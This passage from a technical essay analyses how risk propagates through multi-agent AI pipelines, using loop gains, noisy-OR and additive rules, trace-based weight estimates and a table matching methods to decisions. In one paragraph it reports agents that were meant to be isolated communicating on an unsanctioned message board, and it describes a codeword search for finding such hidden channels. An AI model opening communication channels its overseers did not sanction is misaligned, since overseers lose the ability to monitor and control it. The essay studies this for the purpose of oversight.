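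The coin flips had a spectral radius of about 1.19, so they would also count as a cascade. Liu argues that the real matrices still stand out because their radii are higher. But six coefficients averaging 0.169 would give a radius of about 1.34 if they were similar in size, which is higher than the mixed group's 1.30. A radius of 1.19 is possible only if the coefficients are extremely uneven.

The direct test of the cascade is also weak. Each of the three DeepSeek agents judged the other two for 20 rounds, and the diversity of their preferences, measured as entropy, fell by 0.9% to 1.6%. The agents started with equal preferences for all five strategies, which is the highest possible entropy, so any change would have lowered it. In another experiment, where one agent judged another without a loop, entropy ended about 2% below the maximum.

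Liu had agent A judge B, then B judge C, and finally C judge A. Liu treated this as a chain, but the last step closes a loop, so the product of the three coefficients, 0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191 = 0.0055, resembles a loop gain. The average over four repetitions was 0.0126. By this measure, almost nothing of A's original preference came back to A. The coefficients include random drift and do not measure factual errors, but the result does not support the idea that loops between such agents amplify by default.

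### Estimating weights from logs

Instead of fitting one weight to a whole network, a team can estimate each edge separately from traces, which are logs of what every component produced in a run. For noisy-OR, it needs two numbers: how often the coder fails when the plan is sound, and how often it fails when the plan is faulty. The first is the coder's own risk b. The second is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − w), so:

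w = 1 − (1 − failure rate with a faulty plan) / (1 − failure rate with a sound plan)

If the coder fails on 20% of sound plans and 60% of faulty ones, the weight is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

This estimate is too high if hard tasks make both components more likely to fail. Suppose half of all tasks are hard. The planner fails on 20% of these and the coder on 40%, independently of each other, and neither fails on easy tasks. No faults pass from planner to coder, so the true weight is 0. But faulty plans occur only on hard tasks, so the coder fails 40% of the time when the plan is faulty and 18% when it is sound, and the formula gives a weight of 0.27.

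In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) reduce this problem by comparing repeated runs on the same input. They ran a company's question-answering system three times on each of 500 inputs, which gave 1,500 traces. For each pair of runs on the same input, they measured how much each component's output differed. They define an edge's sensitivity as the average ratio of the downstream difference to the upstream difference, and call the edge an amplifier if its sensitivity is above 1 and an absorber if it is below 1.

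| Edge | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Occurrence lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter → document search | 1.128 | 0.650 | 0.994 |
| Rewriter → planner | 0.297 | 0.141 | 0.27 |
| Signal analysis → planner | 0.857 | 0.327 | 0.041 |
| Document search → planner | 0.295 | 0.230 | 0.27 |
| Document search → composer | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.04 |
| Planner → composer | 1.069 | 0.537 | 0.14 |

The rewriter rephrases the user's question, signal analysis classifies it, and the composer writes the answer. The last column shows how much the chance of any difference in the downstream output increases when the upstream output differs.

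The two edges that amplify changes on average absorb them in most runs. On the edge from rewriter to document search, the median ratio is 0.65, but a minority of cases with very large ratios raise the mean above 1. Nilayam and Nayak trace some of these cases to a single changed word that made the search return different documents. A weight of 1.128 would be wrong for nearly every run, overstating the usual effect and greatly understating the rare large one.

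Even for estimating average harm, the mean ratio of downstream to upstream differences is the wrong weight, because it gives small upstream changes too much influence. Suppose an upstream difference of 0.1 leads to a downstream difference of 0.3, and one of 0.8 leads to 0.4. The ratios are 3 and 0.5, which average 1.75. But the differences total 0.7 downstream and 0.9 upstream, so the weight that gives the right total is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

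Signal analysis has a mean ratio of 0.857 to the planner, but the occurrence lift shows that the planner's output changed almost as often when signal analysis gave the same result both times. Much of the 0.857 may therefore come from the planner's own variation or its other inputs. The paper suggests a regression on all upstream components to separate their contributions. For use in a risk model, the regression would also need a constant term for changes in the planner's output that occur without any change upstream.

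These numbers all measure only how much an output changes. Two differently worded answers can both be correct, and a small change to one figure in an answer can make it dangerous. To get transmission weights for risk, a team would have to mark each output as correct or faulty, or estimate the harm it would cause.

### Do measured weights multiply along a path?

The sum over paths assumes that weights multiply along each path and that the products add up across paths. Nilayam and Nayak tested the multiplication for two pairs of components and found that the products were within about 4% of the directly measured sensitivity. Their tables also allow the same check on a second company system and on a public question-answering chain, where the agreement is much worse:

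| Path | Product of the edges | Measured from start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter → document search → planner → composer | 0.356 | 0.366 |
| Signal analysis → planner → composer | 0.916 | 0.879 |
| Second system: fast planner → search → reranker | 14.9 | 9.0 |
| Second system: slow planner → search → reranker | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Public chain: first query → first search → second query | 1.13 | 3.23 |

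In the second system, any additional routes from the planners to the reranker should have raised the measured figures above the product, but the measured figures are lower. In the public chain, the second query may vary a lot on its own, which would add to the measured figure.

Adding up paths does not work even in the first system. Three paths lead from the rewriter to the composer, with products of 0.356, 0.353 and 0.317. The additive rule would give their sum, 1.03, which is almost three times the measured 0.366. The likely reason is that each edge's ratio already includes indirect effects. A change in the rewriter's output also changes the search results, and both affect the planner. The ratio from rewriter to planner covers this combined effect, so adding the path through the search counts part of it twice. In a cycle, this double counting would be repeated on every trip. The additive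 rule needs weights for direct effects alone.

The graph can also change from run to run. When the researchers changed the rewriter's instructions, the system took a different sequence of steps in 37.5% of comparisons, compared with 12.9% without any intervention. Telling the rewriter that it already had enough context removed the document search in some runs. A single matrix of weights cannot represent a system whose edges appear and disappear. As with loops of varying length, the analyst would have to average over the common sequences.

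The tests also do not cover cycles. The first system has a planning loop of up to five rounds, but the framework unrolls it, and none of the six measured edges leads back to an earlier component. The second system and the public chain have no such loop. The 4% agreement therefore provides no evidence about what happens when risk returns to its source.

A team could measure a loop gain directly by planting errors. In the coding assistant, it could take 200 correct drafts and insert a mistake into a copy of each. The reviewer would read the faulty copy, but the coder would get the correct draft with the reviewer's comments, so the mistake could return only through the comments. If 60 of the 200 revised drafts contained the mistake, the loop gain for failure probabilities would be 0.3. The team could then send those 60 drafts through the loop again in the same way. If the loop gain is constant,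 about 18 should still contain the mistake after the second pass. A very different number would mean that one weight per edge is not enough to describe the loop.

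## Which method suits which decision?

Measuring every weight in a large system requires planting many errors, so most teams will have to estimate some weights. How much a wrong estimate distorts the result depends on the rule, the strength of the loops and whether the graph is complete. How much that distortion matters depends on the decision, because some decisions need only a ranking or a list of affected components.

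### The Air Force comparison

The multiplicative ("reliability") rule was the least sensitive to its inputs when Gallagher and colleagues compared it with the worst-input and additive rules in September 2020. The rules come from *Risk Framework for an Organizational System With Major Components* (Hall, Gallagher and Fenn, 2020), which presents a framework for combining the risks of very different parts of the US Air Force. Experts judge how strongly the parts depend on one another, and a maximum likelihood method finds the dependencies that best fit their judgments.

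The scores that go into these rules measure where a result falls between success and failure, not the probability of failure. Gallagher (2014), in *Risk Assessment Framework*, a set of Air Force slides, illustrates the scale with a man driving to a briefing. Four gallons of gas would meet the plan and two would mean failure. He expects to have 2.1, which is 95% of the way to failure, but this doesn't mean he has a 95% chance of running out. The drive should take 58 minutes, which is 37% of the way to failure on a scale from 48 to 75. The gas is rated "high" risk and the drive "moderate". The briefing gets the worse rating, so four more dollars of gas would lower it to "moderate". Hall and colleagues' scale also runs between defined points for success and failure. Multiplying such scores gives a usable index, but not a probability of failure.

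A small test on the coding assistant shows where the robustness comes from. The components' own failure probabilities are again 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, and the reviewer-to-coder weight is 0.5. Noisy-OR takes the place of the reliability rule. For the worst input, we can use a rule from *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*, which gives each component either its own risk or the largest risk that reaches it along any one path, whichever is higher. The table shows how much the coder's figure rises:

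| Change in the inputs | Additive | Noisy-OR | Worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-to-coder weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 11% | 7% | 0% |
| All own risks rise by 10% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Changing this weight affects the noisy-OR result less than the result from addition, because an extra upstream fault makes no difference if the coder has already failed for another reason. The change doesn't affect the worst-input result at all, because the coder's own risk is larger than any risk that reaches it. Which rule looks most robust therefore depends partly on which inputs the test varies. The worst-input rule would look most robust if the test varied only this weight, but less robust than noisy-OR if it varied the components' own risks.

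It also depends on how large the risks are. The next table uses two agents that read each other's answers and shows each agent's fixed point for two values of the weight:

| Own risk of each agent | Rule | Weight 0.85 | Weight 0.95 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Additive | 0.067 | 0.200 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | Noisy-OR | 0.063 | 0.168 | 2.7 |
| 0.30 | Noisy-OR | 0.741 | 0.896 | 1.2 |

When the own risk is 0.30, changing the weight hardly affects the noisy-OR result because the probabilities are already close to 1. At an own risk of 0.01, noisy-OR is almost as sensitive to the weight as addition is. Scores on the Air Force scale can easily be 0.3 or higher, whereas a component of an AI product may fail in only 1% of tasks. The advantage Gallagher and colleagues found could therefore be much smaller for AI systems.

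The weights may also be harder to guess. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a language model can do very well at a complex task and badly at a simple one, so experience with human colleagues is a poor guide. It also says that agents typically accept flawed input without question. If so, many weights are close to 1, where the estimates matter most.

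An AI team has much less need than the Air Force to choose a rule for its robustness. The Air Force used the framework for hypothetical future wars, so it had no outcomes to compare with the scores. A coding assistant may finish thousands of tasks a week, so its developers can check which rule best predicts the failures.

### How an error in the loop gain grows

Consider a single cycle with loop gain g. A dollar of risk that enters it adds g dollars on its first return, g² on its second, and so on:

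1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

This multiplier grows slowly at first and then very fast. An error of 0.05 in the loop gain has these effects:

| Estimated loop gain | Multiplier if the true gain is 0.05 lower | Multiplier as estimated | Multiplier if the true gain is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 1.54 |
| 0.6 | 2.22 | 2.50 | 2.86 |
| 0.9 | 6.67 | 10 | 20 |

If the estimated gain is g and the true gain is g + e, the true multiplier is the estimated one times 1 / (1 − e/(1 − g)). The effect of the error therefore depends on its size relative to 1 − g, the distance between the estimated gain and 1. An error of 0.05 is 7% of that distance at a gain of 0.3 and 50% at a gain of 0.9.

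Using the best single estimate also underestimates the average risk. If gains of 0.85 and 0.95 are equally likely, the average multiplier is 13.3, but the multiplier for the average gain is only 10.

The same formula shows how many errors a team would have to plant to measure the gain. In the test described earlier, the team inserts n mistakes and counts how many survive one trip around the loop. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(g(1 − g)/n). To know the multiplier to within about 10%, this margin has to be a tenth of 1 − g, which requires:

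n ≈ 384 × g / (1 − g)

That is about 165 planted errors at a gain of 0.3 and about 3,500 at 0.9. The calculation assumes that a mistake does the same damage each time it returns, so the loop gain for harm equals the share of mistakes that survive.

Limiting the number of rounds is often easier than measuring the gain precisely. If a mistake can return at most twice, a loop with gain g has a multiplier of 1 + g + g². For gains between 0.85 and 0.95, the multiplier is between 2.57 and 2.85, compared with 6.67 to 20 when there is no limit. A team with a strong loop and a poor estimate of its gain can therefore make the risk much more predictable by enforcing a limit in software.

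Even a precise measurement may not apply to other kinds of content. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how strongly an agent's endorsement of a value, such as "detachment" or "national security", follows the average endorsement of five other agents. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficients for three example values were 0.28, 0.59 and 0.98. Averaged over 56 values, the coefficient ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B.

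These coefficients describe values, so they can't serve as weights for factual errors. But if errors varied as much, two agents that read only each other would have a loop gain of 0.08, 0.35 or 0.96, depending on the subject, with multipliers of 1.1, 1.5 and 25 respectively. A team that averaged the coefficients first would get a gain of 0.38 and a multiplier of 1.6, and would miss the one subject on which the loop is dangerous.

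The task matters as well. Liu and colleagues also told the planner in a three-agent writing pipeline to hold a certain value, without telling the drafter or the reviser. For "national security", the coefficient was 0.81, so about two thirds of the change should have survived the two handoffs. Instead, the planner's outline and the final essay both scored 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, up from 4 without the instruction. Because 7 is the highest score, the scale may hide some weakening, but the result is a reason to measure weights in the workflow where the team will use them.

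This precision is unnecessary when loops are weak. *Risk impact pathway analysis (RIPA)* (Faraji, Mouratidis and Al Zakwani, 2026) applies an additive rule to an AI-driven metering system for oil and gas with 21 components. Each weight is the product of four numbers between 0 and 1: the strength of the link, how critical the receiver is, and the lack of resilience at each end. The virtual flow meter and the real-time data service depend on each other. The paper's typical link strengths give weights of about 0.04 in each direction, so the loop gain is about 0.002. Even if both weights were twice as large, this cycle would add less than 1% to the risk.

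Faraji and colleagues also raised and lowered the link strengths by 20%, and the total risk of three components varied by only 3.8 to 6.9 percentage points. This is only weak evidence that the link strengths hardly matter. The three totals started between 91.6% and 98.9%, and one reached 100%, so they had little room to rise. One component inherited about 41 points of its risk, so under the additive rule, 20% weaker links should have lowered its total by at least 8 points, but the reported drop was 3.4. A ceiling on the scores, rather than the additive rule, probably kept the totals stable.

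### Edges missing from the graph

Suppose the coding assistant's planner reads notes that the coder saves, but the graph omits this dependency. With a reviewer-to-coder weight of 0.5, the analyst's figures are 10 dollars for the planner, 39.29 for the coder and 28.57 for the reviewer. A direct solver, repeated updating and interval iteration all give these figures because they solve the same incomplete equations.

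If the missing edge has a weight of 0.2, the planner inherits some extra risk x. Each dollar of it raises the coder's risk by s dollars, and a fifth of that comes back to the planner. For a missing edge of weight w from a source to a reader:

x = w × (source's risk + s × x), so x = w × source's risk / (1 − w × s)

Here s is 0.71, so the extra risk is 0.2 × 39.29 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.71) = 9.17 dollars. The planner's true figure is 19.17 dollars, almost twice the original. The coder's rises to 45.83 dollars and the reviewer's to 32.50. An analyst can try suspected edges in this formula one at a time to see which would change the result enough to be worth investigating.

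Analysts leave out some edges deliberately. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) counts a transfer of stress between power lines only if it exceeds a threshold, to avoid a matrix full of tiny entries. It notes that the resulting failure paths and risk figures may depend on that threshold. In the earlier example of ten agents that all read one another with weights of 0.1, the full calculation gives each agent ten times its own risk. A threshold just above 0.1 would remove every edge and leave each agent with only its own risk. Repeating the calculation with half the threshold would restore the edges and reveal the problem.

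Other edges form without anyone's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. An analyst who relied on the intended design would have treated these agents as independent.

Teams can search for undeclared edges by adapting the codeword experiment from *From Spark to Fire*. They put a different random codeword into each component's output, then search for it in everything the other components read or write. If a codeword turns up somewhere no declared path leads, the graph is missing an edge. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the graph is complete, because agents may paraphrase what they read or use the hidden channel only on certain tasks.

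### Five decisions

A *harm budget* needs an amount of money, so the additive rule suits it. The relevant figure is the expected harm where the output leaves the system. If the software limits the number of rounds, unrolling the loop to that limit gives this figure without counting paths that cannot occur. A shorter cutoff would make the figure too low, and an attenuation factor would make it depend on a number the analyst picked. The spectral radius of the original weights is still worth checking because it shows how quickly the harm would grow if the round limit failed.

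For *choosing which component to repair*, total risk can be misleading. Suppose a release agent with no faults of its own publishes whatever the reviewer approves. Its total risk is 28.57 dollars, the same as the reviewer's, but improving the agent's own work would save nothing. The inverse matrix from the section on repeated updating is a better guide. It shows that most of the 28.57 dollars comes from the coder's own faults, so the coder should be repaired first. Total risk is more useful for deciding where to add a check. A check that stopped half of the harm at the release agent would save 14.29 dollars.

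Faraji and colleagues recommend ranking components by total risk and by the most dangerous paths. In their simulation, this achieved a 78% larger risk reduction than ranking components by their own risk. But they measured both strategies with the same model that had produced the recommended ranking. Either strategy could also reduce risk only slightly, because strengthening a component in their formula lowers only inherited risk. Inherited risk averaged 1.55 points of the 65.76-point average total, so eliminating all of it would have lowered that total by only 2.4%.

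Simpler graph statistics are not a safe substitute. Liu and colleagues tried to predict how much a disturbance at one agent would change the final outputs, using a formula based on the measured coefficient, the share of outputs the agent can reach and its number of incoming edges. The formula explained only 12% of the variation across 144 cases, and in star-shaped networks the correlation was negative. Because the formula does not follow weights along paths, this result does not test the additive rule. Anyone who ranks components by their weights should still repeat the ranking while varying the weights within their margins of error, and treat components that often swap places as tied.

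*Quarantine* begins after a component has failed. Speed matters more than precision, so the operator can stop everything downstream of the failure without estimating any weights. If the graph has cycles, the rule should count only failed upstream components, not blocked ones. Stopping everything downstream will usually stop more than necessary. For example, a fault travels along a path of three edges with weights of 0.1 only once in a thousand cases. Once the immediate danger is over, the operator can work out which agents to restart first by sampling which edges transmit, with the failed component marked as faulty at the start of every trial.

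*Delegating a task* to one of several agents requires an estimate of how often each would fail at that kind of task. Trust scores rarely provide one, and a good record in one subject may mean little in another if the agents' abilities are very uneven. The best-path rule can still produce a shortlist that closed rings of agents cannot enter without an outside endorsement, but the operator has to limit how many new agents each endorser can add. Trial tasks with known answers are more informative for comparing the shortlisted agents. An agent that completes 300 of them without a failure has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, as long as the trials resemble the real work.

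*Release approval* is the decision where underestimating the failure rate does the most damage. The best evidence comes from testing each strongly connected group as a whole. Showing that a group's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. For rarer failures, the team needs a model. Starting noisy-OR updates with every probability at 1 gives the model's most cautious estimate. That estimate is usually too high when each component can go wrong only once per task, but it can be too low if faults reinforce one another or the graph is missing an edge.

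An average over all outputs can also hide a large change in one of them. In 60 configurations that Liu and colleagues tested, the largest change in any single output was on average 2.4 times the mean change across all outputs. The approval test should therefore have a separate limit for each output.

| Decision | Method | Meaning of the figure | Direction of error | Cost | Check to run beside it |
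|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm budget | Additive rule, unrolled to the real number of rounds | Average loss per batch where the output leaves the system | Too high if losses overlap; too low if edges are missing | Easy to calculate, but every weight needs measuring | Spectral radius of the original weights |
| Ranking components for repair | Contributions from the inverse matrix | Loss avoided by removing a component's own faults | Either way; close ranks may swap | One direct solution, with the same weights | Repeat with the weights varied within their margins |
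| Quarantine | Stop everything downstream of the failure | Components the fault could have reached | Stops too many; misses undeclared routes | A quick graph search, plus lost work | Codeword search for missing edges |
| Choosing an agent to delegate to | Shortlist by best trust path, then trial tasks | Failure rate on that kind of task | Too low if the trials are easier than the real work | Hundreds of trials per agent | Limit on new agents per endorser |
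| Release approval | Test of the whole loop; noisy-OR from above for rare failures | Upper limit on the failure probability | Usually too high; too low if faults reinforce one another or edges are missing | Thousands of runs, repeated after every major change | Separate limit for each output, and a severe stress scenario |
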